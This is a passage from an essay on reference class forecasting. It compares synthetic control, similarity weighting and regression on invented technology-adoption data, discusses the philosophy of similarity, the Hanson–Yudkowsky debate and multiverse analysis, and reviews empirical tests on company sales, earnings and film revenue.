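(distance between target and composite)² + λ × Σwⱼ(distance between target and donor j)².

With a very small λ, the penalty only breaks ties, and the result is the mixture of A, B and D because its members are closest to the target. A larger λ gives closer donors but a worse match. At λ = 1 the best mixture is 30% A and 70% B, with a mismatch of 2.7, a breadth of 6.6 and a forecast of 13.5 years. From λ = 4 upwards only B is left, and the forecast is B's 15 years. As λ increases, the penalised method moves from a pure synthetic control to the single nearest neighbour. *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) uses the same penalty for planning experiments.

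### Why a match on attributes may not be enough

If the outcome is a linear function of the attributes, every mixture that matches the target gives the right forecast, apart from chance. Suppose years = a + b₁ × cost + b₂ × breadth holds for all technologies. Any mixture with an average cost of 3 and an average breadth of 7 then has an average outcome of a + 3b₁ + 7b₂, which is also the value for the target. The forecaster doesn't have to estimate a, b₁ or b₂, which is an advantage over regression when the record is short. The four mixtures agree to within about a year because the six invented outcomes are nearly linear in cost and breadth.

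When the relation between attributes and outcomes is curved, a mixture that matches the target exactly can still give a bad forecast. In an example from Abadie and colleagues, an equal mixture of a state that is 65% White and one that is 95% White matches a state that is 80% White, but it predicts that state's outcomes well only if outcomes change roughly in proportion to racial composition. Suppose very expensive technologies spread far more slowly than the others, and F took 80 years instead of 40. The forecast from A, B and F would rise from 14.4 years to 19.4, while the one from A, B and D would stay at 13.9. Both mixtures still match the target exactly, so the error can't be detected from the quality of the match. Penalising distant donors, or removing them from the pool, reduces this error, because most curves are nearly straight over a short distance.

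A mixture's weights also can't be read as a base rate. A and B reached half of firms within 20 years and D did not, so successes have 6/7 (86%) of the weight, but that isn't the target's chance of success. D took 22 years at least partly because it cost twice as much as the target, and it is in the mixture only to balance A's low cost. The mixture of A and C matches the target equally well and would give 100%. Similarity weighting has less of this problem because it gives heavy weight only to cases that are individually close to the target.

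### Forecasting a new case

Synthetic control was designed to estimate what would have happened without a particular event. Some of its main strengths don't carry over to forecasting a new case.

The first difference is how much history the forecaster has to match. California had 19 years of cigarette sales data before the law. If firms have used a technology for ten years, a forecaster could line up past technologies by years since launch, build a composite that matches the new one's first ten years, and use the composite's next ten years as the forecast. For a technology that nobody has used yet, she can match only its recorded attributes, and has no evidence that the composite is similar in other ways. With two or three years of adoption data, she may get a close match by luck. Abadie suggests using strong predictors other than past outcomes to reduce this risk when the history is short,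 but the forecaster has to know what those predictors are.

The California study also compared states over the same years. A recession or a new health warning would have affected Utah and Nevada as well as California, so much of its effect would cancel out in the comparison. Past technologies spread in different decades, so comparing them does not remove the effects of different interest rates and regulations.

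Sound advice for estimating the effect of a past event can mislead a forecaster. To estimate what would have happened without German reunification, it makes sense to exclude a country that had an unrelated banking crisis. But if a forecaster excludes every past technology that a war or a lawsuit delayed, she is assuming that the new technology will face no such delay. She should keep those cases unless she has a reason to think that assumption is true.

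The composites in the placebo tests predict outcomes that played no part in choosing the weights, but they use the donors' actual outcomes in the years being predicted. In the California study, 19 donor states had composites that fitted nearly as well before 1988 as California's did, or better, and none of these states later fell as far below its composite as California did. The composite for West Germany dated to 1980 also did well over the following decade. These results show that the weights remained good for a decade. However, someone forecasting West German income in 1980 would not have known Austrian income in 1990, so a real forecast would also have included the error in forecasting the donors.

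A forecaster who relies on completed past cases doesn't have that extra error, and she can test her composites by leaving out one case at a time. For technology C, the exact match with the closest members mixes B, D and E and gives 22.6 years, compared with the actual 20. For E, it mixes C, D and F and gives 34.7 years, compared with the actual 35. These are good results, but only two of the six technologies can be tested this way, because each of the other four lies outside the range of the remaining five.

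### Picking the specification

Abadie also claims that synthetic control makes it harder to search for a wanted result. The weights depend only on data from before the event, so researchers can choose and even publish them before they know the later outcomes. But in many studies the later outcomes are already available when researchers start work, and researchers still have to decide which attributes and earlier outcomes to match.

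Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, measured how much freedom this gives. They took seven ways of using the earlier outcomes, similar to those in published studies: matching every earlier period, the first three quarters of them, the first half, the odd ones, the even ones, only their average, or only the first, middle and last. They then ran the placebo test with each version on simulated data for 20 cases in which the event had no effect. A single version gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With 12 earlier periods, at least one of the seven did so in about 14% of simulations, so a researcher who tried them all would nearly triple her chance of finding an effect that wasn't there. The figure would have been 30% if the seven tests were unrelated, but their results overlap a good deal. The problem remained even with 400 earlier periods.

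Real data gave similar results. The researchers took American wage and employment figures, pretended that randomly chosen states had adopted a policy at random dates, and counted only composites that fitted well. With 12 periods before the pretend policy, at least one version showed a significant effect in 13% to 26% of the trials, depending on the outcome and on whether the data covered men or women.

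Two of the seven versions were much worse than the rest. In the simulations, one donor was the right match for the target and should have received all the weight. With 12 earlier periods and no long-run trend in the data, the version that matched only the average put more than 80% of the weight on the wrong donors, and the version that matched only three periods put more than 45% on them. The other five misplaced between 23% and 32%. Ferman and colleagues recommend dropping the two worst versions, which removes most of the problem when the history is long but not when it is short. They also recommend reporting several versions and basing the test on the average across them.

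The California study had matched sales in only three of its 19 years, so a reanalysis tried 14 versions, the original seven with and without the other attributes. The versions that fitted well all found a reduction of similar size. California ranked between first and third among the 39 states. If the law had no effect, the chance of ranking that high would be between 2.6% and 7.7%, and the average over the best-fitting versions gave 7.7%. The reanalysis still supports the finding that the law reduced smoking, but with less certainty than the original figure suggests.

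A study of oil discoveries had a different result. The economist Brock Smith had estimated how a 1972 discovery affected income in Ecuador. All 14 versions of the analysis fitted the earlier data well, but only two found a significant effect, and the average over all 14 gave a chance of 31%. Smith had used neither of those two, but another researcher could have reported one and pointed to its good fit.

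Technology forecasters have even more freedom, because they already know every donor's outcome and can see how each change to the donor pool affects the forecast. Someone who wants to forecast slower adoption for the target could argue that technology A doesn't belong in the pool, perhaps because the government subsidised it. That argument may be right. The best remaining mixture, 90% B and 10% D, has a cost of 3.3 and a breadth of 6.1, which still looks close to the target, but the forecast rises from 13.9 years to 15.7. To guard against such choices, someone who hasn't seen the adoption times could choose the donor pool and attributes, or the forecaster could publish the forecast for every pool she considered.

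## The objection that choosing attributes is already an inside view

Similarity weighting, regression and synthetic control all require someone to choose which attributes of past cases to use. A sceptic can object that this choice brings back the inside view that a base rate was meant to replace. A forecaster who scores technologies on installation cost and breadth of use presumably believes that firms adopt cheap, versatile technologies sooner. She got that belief by thinking about how firms make decisions, so even careful calculations depend on a causal theory that she hasn't tested.

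Fixed classes face the same objection. Even Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who defend them, concede that finding the right class takes "both art and science".

### Any two things are alike in some respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general argument in his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, where he calls similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Any two things share some property, so calling them similar means little until we say in what respect. In one of his examples, a bystander looking at airport luggage notices shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and a passenger cares about who owns each bag and where it is going. The pilot can correctly judge two bags to be alike even though the passenger correctly judges them to be different.

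Counting shared properties does not remove the need to choose attributes. Quine (1969) considered the proposal that *a* is more similar to *b* than to *c* if it shares more properties with *b*. He replied that we would then have to settle what counts as a property. If every set of things counts as a property, any two things share countless properties.

The physicist Satosi Watanabe turned this into a theorem, usually called the ugly duckling theorem because, by its count, an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

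A yes-or-no property divides three of the invented technologies, A, B and F, into those that have it and those that lack it. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to divide them, and each counts here as one property. A and B share two of the eight: one that holds only for them, such as having a cost score below 5, and one that holds for all three, such as being a technology. B and F are very different in cost and breadth, but they also share two, because both are technologies and both have an odd cost score (3 and 9). A and F are both technologies whose breadth score is not a multiple of three, so every pair shares exactly two properties. With all six technologies there are 64 properties, and every pair shares 16. In general, n cases have 2ⁿ properties, and each pair shares a quarter of them.

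Nobody thinks odd cost scores matter, but the count becomes informative only once we give "costs less than 5" more weight than "has an odd cost score", and we can't derive that weighting from logic alone. Some philosophers would count only natural properties, meaning those that mark real divisions in the world. Peter Gärdenfors objected in 2000 that this still leaves arbitrarily many properties. A forecaster would also have to learn from science which properties are natural.

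Some similarities don't appear in a table of scores. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a match between systems of relations, whether or not the things related are alike. An electric motor and a computer have few parts in common, but many firms had to reorganise their work before they benefited from either one. A forecaster who notices this parallel can add a column for it, but she would do so only if she already thought that reorganisation slows adoption.

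Goodman and Watanabe showed that judgements of similarity need weights, but some weights may still be better than others. Quine thought that natural selection had given people roughly workable standards of similarity and that science improves on them. A forecaster may therefore have good reasons for her weights, but the sceptic will point out that those reasons are beliefs about causes.

### What the choice does to the 93%

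The 93% forecast from similarity weighting gives a point of cost the same weight as a point of breadth. If only breadth counts, the closest case is D, which has the same breadth as the target but took 22 years, and the forecast falls to 46%. If only cost counts, the closest case is B, which took 15 years, and the forecast rises to 96%.

Even the scale used to score an attribute affects the forecast. A researcher who scores breadth from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10 doubles every difference in breadth and so gives it more weight, perhaps unintentionally. This lowers the forecast to 84%. Doubling the cost scale instead raises it to 99%.

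The choice of attributes can matter even more. Suppose a historian suggests a third attribute, how much a firm has to reorganise its work to use the technology, and scores A to F at 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8. The new technology is cheap and has many uses, but firms would have to reorganise a lot, so it scores 6.

| What counts towards distance | Closest case | Chance of half of firms within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
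| Cost and breadth | B | 93% |
| Breadth only | D | 46% |
| Cost only | B | 96% |
| Cost and breadth, with breadth on a doubled scale | B | 84% |
| Cost and breadth, with cost on a doubled scale | B | 99% |
| Cost, breadth and reorganisation | D | 51% |
| Reorganisation only | D | 10% |

Cost and reorganisation have a correlation of 0.99 across the six past technologies, so it is hard to tell from these cases which one delayed adoption. The new technology is low on one and fairly high on the other. To choose between the estimates of 96% and 10%, the forecaster has to ask why firms waited, which is an inside-view question.

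*Two spans of the bridge of inference* (2024) revives an image for this from the statisticians Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey. A geneticist who experiments on one race of fruit fly can use statistics to draw conclusions about that race. She usually wants to extend them to the whole species, or even to other insects, which requires some knowledge of biology. Her inference is like a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island. Statistics takes her to the island, and knowledge of the subject takes her the rest of the way. A different study design can bring the island closer to the far bank, but she still has to cross the second span. A forecaster crosses a similar span when she applies a rate from past technologies to a new one.

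### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson have argued about these choices since at least 2005. That year, on a mailing list, Hanson suggested forecasting supposedly unprecedented events by collecting past predictions of such events. He would record how many came true and how long they took, then use regression to account for the predictions' other characteristics.

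Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find in this class when he chose it. He also thought a longer list of criteria would make the problem worse, because each criterion gives the forecaster another chance to favour the answer she wants. He accepted an outside view only where the class is obvious and anyone can look up what happened the last dozen times people tried much the same thing.

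Hanson and Yudkowsky later disagreed about how suddenly advanced AI would change the world. Hanson compared it with earlier jumps in the rate of growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated that the next kind of growth would have a doubling time of one or two weeks. Another blogger classed the belief in such a change with other beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky replied that he could also choose a class, one containing the origin of life and the start of human design, which would imply that forecasts of continuity are far too cautious. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* he called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

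Yudkowsky accepts the experiments behind the outside view, but he thinks they cover only new cases that are as similar to the old ones as the old ones are to each other. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished earlier essays. The new essay was as similar to the earlier ones as those were to each other. When a new case differs more than that from past cases, Yudkowsky calls the comparison an analogy, and he would rather reason about causes and settle for vague predictions.

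This test is sensible, but it also requires a distance metric. On cost and breadth, the cheap technologies A, B and C average 2.9 apart and the target averages 1.7 from them, so the target passes. On reorganisation, they average 2 apart and the target is 3.7 from them, so it fails. Even the essay example requires some judgement, since a student could count this year's essays, those in the same subject or every essay he has written.

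Hanson sees inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and he does not claim that there is a single correct class. Views near the outside end use surface features that many people know to be useful, while views near the inside end use longer chains of inference about internal workings. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) quotes him recommending "categories and similarity maps" that a substantial intellectual community has found useful on related problems. He argues that people invent new abstractions much faster than they can test them, so they should test new ones on familiar matters before applying them to the distant future. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Hanson says that the abstractions he relies on most come from the economic growth literature.

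Hanson has a good answer to the charge that a forecaster can pick whatever attributes she likes. She has less room to steer the forecast if she uses an attribute from a long line of adoption studies, such as installation cost, than if she invents one for the case. Critics can also compare the track records of different attributes, which is more productive than arguing over which class feels right. In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson suggests testing an abstraction on examples and against others that cover the same subject, though he admits there is no general method.

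But a community can be wrong for centuries. One reader of that essay pointed out that the respected scholars who ran medicine before the twentieth century got most things wrong, and argued that only something checkable, such as experimental data, can correct such errors. Forecasters also have to decide which problems are related. Economists may have good evidence that their categories work for farming and industry, but Yudkowsky doubts that much can be learned from those cases about AI that improves itself.

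In 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions Yudkowsky and Hanson had made in passing during their debate. It concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that relying on abstractions with a record of successful prediction looked like a good policy. A commenter thought it reasonable to postpone judging most of the questions. In any case, predictions by two people about one field are weak evidence for a general rule.

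The same difficulty comes up in forecasting questions. *Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 post by a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), asks how likely Kim Jong Un is to stay alive. The reference class could be North Korean men, who have a life expectancy of 68, or his close relatives, who died at 46, 70 and 82. The most relevant class might be dictators of small nuclear states who know that Gaddafi died after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member. The post argues that every reference class depends on a model of the world, so forecasting begins to look like "inside-views all the way down".

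A good model can also make the choice of class less important. When Tesla's shares stood at $1,800, they had spent 90% of the previous year between $200 and $1,000, so a base rate of past prices was useless. One reply to the post recommends modelling the price as a random walk and taking a base rate for how much the prices of Tesla and similar companies move. The forecaster then uses an inside view to find a quantity for which an outside view works, and the exact choice of companies matters much less.

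The sceptic is right that someone who uses a base rate relies on causal beliefs. But believing that cost affects adoption assumes much less than predicting each step by which a particular technology will spread, and this weakens the sceptic's conclusion. The planners in the studies of overruns went wrong by trusting detailed stories, and a short list of attributes leaves out most of that detail.

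In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". He had heard them apply it to reference classes, extrapolated trends, expert opinion and the feeling that an idea sounds weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He listed the things people call outside views and the things they call inside views, and one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive was on both lists. He worried that people were trusting all these methods because of experiments that had tested only reference classes.

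Kokotajlo wanted people to name the method they had used. Yudkowsky predicted that they would call everything "reference class forecasting" instead. *Model Combination and Adjustment* had suggested the smaller change of saying "an outside view", because "the outside view" sounds as if there were only one. Kokotajlo's proposal would help with the running example. Readers who see "93%, from six technologies compared on cost and breadth" can ask why the forecaster chose cost and breadth, which they may not think to do if she calls the same figure the outside view.

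### Learning the weights from outcomes

Statisticians can answer Watanabe by learning the weights from past outcomes. If technologies with similar costs took similar times, but technologies with odd-numbered cost scores did not, cross-validation will give weight to cost and none to whether the score is odd, without anyone needing to know why cost matters. This is a strong reply to the sceptic when there are thousands of cases and a modest list of attributes, but with six cases people still make most of the important choices.

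The procedure can only give weight to attributes that someone has put on the list. With only cost and breadth on the list, cost alone has the lowest total squared error, 1.01, and the forecast is 96%. When reorganisation is added, reorganisation alone has the lowest error of the seven possible combinations, 0.34, and the forecast drops to 10%. Cost and reorganisation each separate the fast technologies from the slow ones perfectly, and reorganisation has the lower error only because C and D are two points apart on it and one point apart on cost.

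That advantage depends on how someone scored D's reorganisation. If a second researcher scores it 5 instead of 6, the errors for cost alone and reorganisation alone are equal. The forecaster must then choose between 96% and 16% with no basis in the data for preferring either.

She also has to choose the formula that turns distance into weight. With cost and breadth as the attributes, replacing e^(−distance) with 1/(1 + distance) lowers the forecast from 93% to 70%. Using e^(−distance²) raises it above 99.9%. All three formulas rank the past cases in the same order.

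The forecast also depends on how the outcome is defined. Suppose B took 15 years to reach half of firms if we count every firm that owned one, but 21 years if we count only firms that used it regularly. Under the second definition, B misses the 20-year limit and the forecast falls from 93% to 42%. Real records have the same problem. Among 83 American rail transit projects, the average cost overrun was 32.4% measured from the estimate when the decision to build was made, and 7.3% measured from the later estimate in the federal funding agreement. Both figures are correct, but the choice between them changes what a regression predicts.

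With a long list of attributes, some are likely to match the outcomes by chance. Suppose we decide by coin toss whether each of the six technologies has some property. The chance that the property perfectly separates the three fast technologies from the three slow ones is 2 in 64, or about 3%. Someone who tries 22 such properties has an even chance of finding at least one that separates them perfectly. Historians can easily think of 22 properties, with a plausible explanation of why each one matters. With 30 cases, half of them fast, a perfect match by chance would be extremely unlikely, but weaker matches would still turn up.

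### How much the choices move real estimates

*Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026) tested this on American mass transit projects. The usual reference classes are administrative categories such as light rail, metro and heavy rail. The post instead used a clustering algorithm to group projects with similar attributes, including track length, number of stations, share of track underground and rolling stock. The algorithm did not use costs or delays. The new groups had different distributions of cost and delay from the usual classes, so the uplifts and the contingencies they implied also changed. The post does not give the size of the changes, so it shows that the definition of similarity matters but not how much money depends on it.

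Clustering doesn't remove the judgement, because the author chose the attributes and had to put them on comparable scales. Track length in metres, for example, would outweigh the share underground, which runs only from 0 to 1. Leaving costs out of the grouping stops the analyst from tuning the groups to get a wanted uplift, but it also means the algorithm can't test whether an attribute is related to overruns. Two projects could have the same number of stations but differ greatly in how hard it is to buy land. The post sensibly recommends that agencies state and justify their criteria, try alternative groupings and disclose how the uplift changes.

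Other researchers have proposed formulas for choosing similar projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe one by Zarghami, who measures how far past projects are from the new one in cost, duration and scope, and excludes the outliers. A critic can repeat that calculation, which is an advantage over an unexplained choice, but Zarghami still chose the three properties to compare.

Social scientists have measured the effect of analysts' choices more directly by giving many teams the same data and question. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates of the odds for darker-skinned players ranged from 11% lower to nearly three times as high, with a median of 31% higher. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations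 of control attributes. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in their estimates.

In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their results ranged from large negative to large positive effects. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in the teams' work, but more than 95% of the variation in the results remained unexplained.

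These studies are good evidence that competent people can unintentionally reach different answers from the same table. But none of the 29 football teams found a significant effect in the opposite direction, so the studies don't show that a table can support every answer. They also measured disagreement about the effect of one attribute. Forecasts can vary less than that, as they did when we dropped D from the regression, unless the target has an unusual combination of attributes, like the cheap technology that requires a lot of reorganisation.

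### Fixing the choices in advance

A forecaster can commit to the attributes, scales, metric and definition of the outcome before she sees any results. This works well for a medical trial, where nobody knows the outcomes yet. It works less well for past technologies, because anyone who knows enough to propose attributes also knows that the telephone took decades to spread. So she may pick attributes that explain the cases she remembers, even if she never opens the data.

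She can still make all her choices before she codes the target, when she can't easily tell which attributes would raise its forecast. She could also take her list from a study done for another purpose, which is close to what Hanson recommends. Or two people who expect different answers could agree on a list before either calculates a forecast. These steps make it harder to steer the forecast, but they don't help if everyone has overlooked the attribute that matters most.

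Blind coding deals with a different problem, which is that a researcher who knows a technology failed may remember it as more expensive or more disruptive than it seemed at the time. To prevent this, someone else can prepare descriptions from documents written before the outcome and remove the names and dates. This may fail for famous technologies, because a coder will recognise a network that lets computers exchange messages. The organiser can ask coders to guess each technology and then check whether the forecast changes when she leaves out the ones they recognised.

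Having two people code every case independently shows how much the scores depend on the coder. Simple agreement can be misleading, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each call 10 of 20 technologies broad and agree on 16 of the 20. Observed agreement is 80% and chance agreement is 50%, so κ is 0.6. If each instead calls 18 of the 20 broad and they still agree on 16, chance agreement rises to 82%, slightly above the observed 80%, and κ falls to −0.11.

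Good agreement between coders shows that they understood the instructions in the same way, but they may still have coded the wrong thing. In the football study, two people independently rated the players' skin tone from photographs. Every team received the same ratings, but their results differed because of choices they made after the coding.

The most useful safeguard for a short record is to publish the forecast under every reasonable set of choices, which Sara Steegen and colleagues called a multiverse analysis in 2016. For the new technology, the forecasts in the table above run from 10% to 99%. The forecaster can then explain what the range depends on. Adoption will probably be fast if cost held firms back and slow if the need to reorganise did, and readers who know something about firms may be able to judge which is more likely.

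If she needs one number, she can average the versions, as *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends, giving more weight to those she finds more relevant. If she thinks cost alone and reorganisation alone are equally good guides, the average is 53%. Choosing the weights is another judgement about causes, but this one is visible to others. But there is no neutral list of versions to average. A reader of *Multitudinous outside views* observed that N stocks can form 2ᴺ different classes, even if the time period is fixed.

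### Language models as coders

A forecaster can now ask a language model to score hundreds of technologies in an afternoon. The model has no stake in the forecast, and others can rerun the same instructions. But someone still writes those instructions and chooses the model. In 2025 Joachim Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 text-coding tasks from 21 published studies with 18 language models, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the results. Coding by the best models they tried led to wrong conclusions for about a third of the hypotheses, and coding by small models did so for about half. They also warned that a researcher who tries a few models and rewordings of the instructions can make almost any result look statistically significant.

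Blind coding is also harder with a language model, because its training text probably describes how each famous technology turned out. In 2024 Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa found signs that knowledge of later events leaked into language models' predictions of companies' risks from earnings calls and of election winners from candidates' biographies. A model that scores an old technology as "hard to adopt" may be drawing on the history of its adoption. If so, the score will predict past outcomes very well but be much less useful for a new technology.

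A text embedding turns a description into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings usually get similar lists. A forecaster can use the distance between two lists as her metric without naming any attributes, but the metric still gives some differences more weight than others, and nobody can say which. Descriptions of the telegraph and the telephone will probably be close because they share a subject, whether or not firms adopted the two at similar speeds. Harald Steck and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for some simple models, training doesn't fix the scale of each number in the list. Two such models can make identical predictions and give very different similarities for the same pair, much as doubling the breadth scale changed the forecast from 93% to 84%.

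Language models are more useful for showing how much the judgement matters. A forecaster can write 20 reasonable versions of the coding instructions, run each with several models, and calculate a forecast from each set of scores, which would take human coders months. If the forecasts cluster around 90%, the wording matters little. If they range from 10% to 99%, she can look for the attributes that cause the spread and have people who know the technologies code those by hand.

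## Which method forecasts better when outcomes are known

A forecaster can compare methods on past cases with leave-one-out cross-validation. On the six invented technologies, regression on cost and breadth has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 2.3 years, compared with 3.8 years for similarity weighting on the same attributes with a bandwidth of 1. Most of the similarity-weighting error comes from A and F, the cheapest and the most expensive technologies. A took 10 years and every other technology took at least 15, so any average of the others overestimates A's time by at least 5 years. On the remaining four technologies, similarity weighting does better, with a typical error of 1.9 years compared with 2.4 for regression. Synthetic control can't be ranked with them because only C and E have exact composites.

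The winner depends on which cases are in the test, and this is also true of tests on real records.

### Growth in company sales

Theising and colleagues used 303,628 yearly records from 21,808 American companies outside finance and property, covering 1950 to 2019. For each company and year, they built a reference class from the earlier records closest to it on a single attribute, such as profit margin. Each class held 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the records available in a window of 5 to 30 years. Combining 27 attributes with these class sizes and windows gave 324 versions for each forecast horizon. They compared these versions with the eleven size classes and official industry classes.

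The researchers first found each company's percentile within its reference class. If a company's sales grew by 8%, and 70% of its class grew by 8% or less, the company was at the 70th percentile. Over many good forecasts, the lowest tenth of companies should end at the 10th percentile, the lower half at the 50th, and so on. If the lowest tenth ends at the 12th percentile instead, the gap is two percentage points. Forecasts without such gaps are calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. The researchers measured calibration by adding up the gaps at nine points between the 1st and 99th percentiles.

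Theising later repeated the test with several attributes at once and added a reference class of every company in the window. The table shows the average gap in percentage points, which is his total divided by nine, for the best version of each method.

| Reference class | 1 year ahead | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies close on several combined attributes | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
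| Companies with a similar past change in profit margin | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| All companies | 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.59 | 3.16 |
| Eleven size classes | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Broad industry classes | 0.73 | 1.58 | 2.37 | 2.85 |

The choice of attribute mattered much more than how the class boundaries were drawn. When Theising and colleagues drew a new class around each company but still used size, the average gap one year ahead was 0.58 points, almost the same as for the fixed size classes. Ten years ahead it was 2.33 points, slightly better than the fixed classes' 2.52. The large improvement came from replacing size with the change in operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) over the previous five to ten years.

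They suggest that margins did well because margins summarize a lot of information about competition and a company's market position. Median growth one year ahead was about zero in the class for a company whose margin had been falling by 3.5 points a year, and 4.7% in the class for one whose margin had been rising by 4.5 points a year. In both classes, growth was about twice as variable as among companies with steady margins. Size may be less useful to a forecaster because, according to Gibrat's law, a company's growth rate doesn't depend on its size.

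This plausibly explains why margins help to predict growth, but it explains the calibration results less well. A class of all companies uses no information about the target, yet it was better calibrated than the size and industry classes at every horizon up to five years. Part of the advantage of margins may come from the design of the test. The best margin version needed a 30-year window, so its one-year forecasts started in 1980, while the best size version used a 5-year window and also forecast 1955 to 1979. More than 40% of the records also lacked the history needed to calculate a six-year change in margin, but when Theising and colleagues reran the test without those records, margin changes still did best.

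Industry classes had the worst results at one, three and five years. At ten years they rose from 289th to 146th among the 336 versions tested, but only because many other versions got worse faster. Their own average gap grew from 2.37 points to 2.85, and they remained behind the size classes. Using 250 industry classes instead of 63 gave worse results at every horizon, so Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics would not have helped here. The ten-year results cover only the 48% of companies that were still in the data.

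### Adding more attributes

Theising's best one-year version uses nine attributes, including assets, sales, margins and share-price ratios. He reduces them to three with principal component analysis, which merges correlated attributes while keeping as much of the variation as possible. A past company enters the reference class if it is among the closest to the target on any of the three. For the manufacturer 3M in 2018, this rule selected 1,074 of 109,792 past records.

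Compared with the best single attribute, this approach reduced the gap by 71% at one year, 50% at three years, 44% at five and 38% at ten. It also usually needed less history. Combining the attributes into a few was important. When Theising matched companies on a long list of current and past attributes without combining them, the gap was 1.7 to 3.7 times as large as with the best single attribute.

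The improvement is smaller than the percentages suggest. At one year, the average gap fell from 0.17 points to 0.05, and few investors would notice the difference between a 90% range that holds 89.8% of outcomes and one that holds 89.95%. The tests used roughly 100,000 to 300,000 forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated method would show an average gap of about 0.07 points over 100,000 independent forecasts, or 0.04 points over 300,000, so the one-year winner is about as good as the test can detect. Theising also picked the winners from 67,420 versions at each horizon and judged them on the same data, so some of their advantage is probably luck. He acknowledges that he did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

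### Calibration and sharpness

A calibrated forecast can still be of little use. Suppose 40 of 50 cheap technologies succeed, and 10 of 50 expensive ones do. One forecaster gives all 100 technologies a 50% chance of success. Another gives each cheap one an 80% chance and each expensive one a 20% chance. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps an investor choose between technologies. The second forecaster's forecasts are sharper, meaning more concentrated on particular outcomes. For a quantity such as sales growth, a sharper forecast has a narrower range.

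A proper scoring rule rewards both properties, because a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probabilities she believes. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.16.

Both sales studies measure calibration but not sharpness. Theising says he was mainly looking for calibrated forecasts, which can be used to correct biased ones. He also points out that scores are comparable only when every method forecasts the same cases, and that many companies lacked some attribute, so keeping only complete records would have distorted the sample. This is a fair objection to scoring all 67,420 versions together, but he could have scored the leading methods in pairs on the companies both covered, much as Theising and colleagues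 did when they checked the result for margins.

The two papers' examples suggest that sharpness matters here. Both papers forecast the growth of 3M and Amazon from 2018. For 3M's growth over the next year, the standard deviation was 12.9 percentage points in the class based on margin changes and 26.4 in the better-calibrated class based on several attributes. For Amazon, the corresponding figures were 14.1 and 47.9, the latter larger than the 32.3 for all companies in the record. These figures exclude the most extreme 2.5% at each end. Across the two companies and four horizons, the newer method, which uses several attributes, gave the wider forecast in seven of eight comparisons.

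The best versions admitted companies that were close on any one of the combined attributes, instead of requiring closeness on all of them. Theising takes this as support for the outside view over a narrow focus on what makes a case unique. Two companies can't show which method is sharper in general, but they suggest that looser classes may also have done better because they resemble the whole market, which makes them easier to calibrate but less informative.

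### Neighbours against regression on earnings

The sales studies compare ways of choosing a class but don't include a regression. Easton, Kapons and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour forecasts with regression directly in *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*. They forecast a company's annual earnings by finding companies with similar recent earnings histories and looking at what those companies earned the following year. They judged the models on out-of-sample forecasts.

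This simple method forecast earnings more accurately than the regression models researchers commonly use. It also beat more complicated nearest-neighbour models, an earlier matching method by Blouin, Core and Guay, and the random walk, which forecasts that next year's earnings will equal this year's. The result held for several measures of error, and for companies with and without analysts following them.

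This setting probably favoured forecasting from close neighbours. Many companies report earnings every year, and recent earnings histories are easy to match, so most targets should have plenty of close neighbours. The relation between past and future earnings is also unlikely to be linear. A company that has just made its first loss may recover quickly, while one in its second year of losses may be in lasting trouble, and a regression with one slope for all companies would miss the difference. A more flexible regression could capture it, so the result doesn't show that forecasting from neighbours would beat every regression.

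### Film revenue

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested similarity on a much smaller scale. In their first study, of private-equity investments, a reference class of analogies gave better results than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. In their second, similarity-based forecasting predicted film revenues better than regression models did.

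Lovallo describes the film study in McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*. The researchers chose 40 comparison films with related genres, actors and storylines. They showed people a poster and a short description of each film, and asked how similar it was to the film being forecast. When the researchers added these ratings to the usual regression variables, such as budget and whether the film was an action film, the average error was 25%. By this account the more accurate method combined similarity with regression, so the study is evidence that similarity ratings add information to a regression, not that they should replace it.

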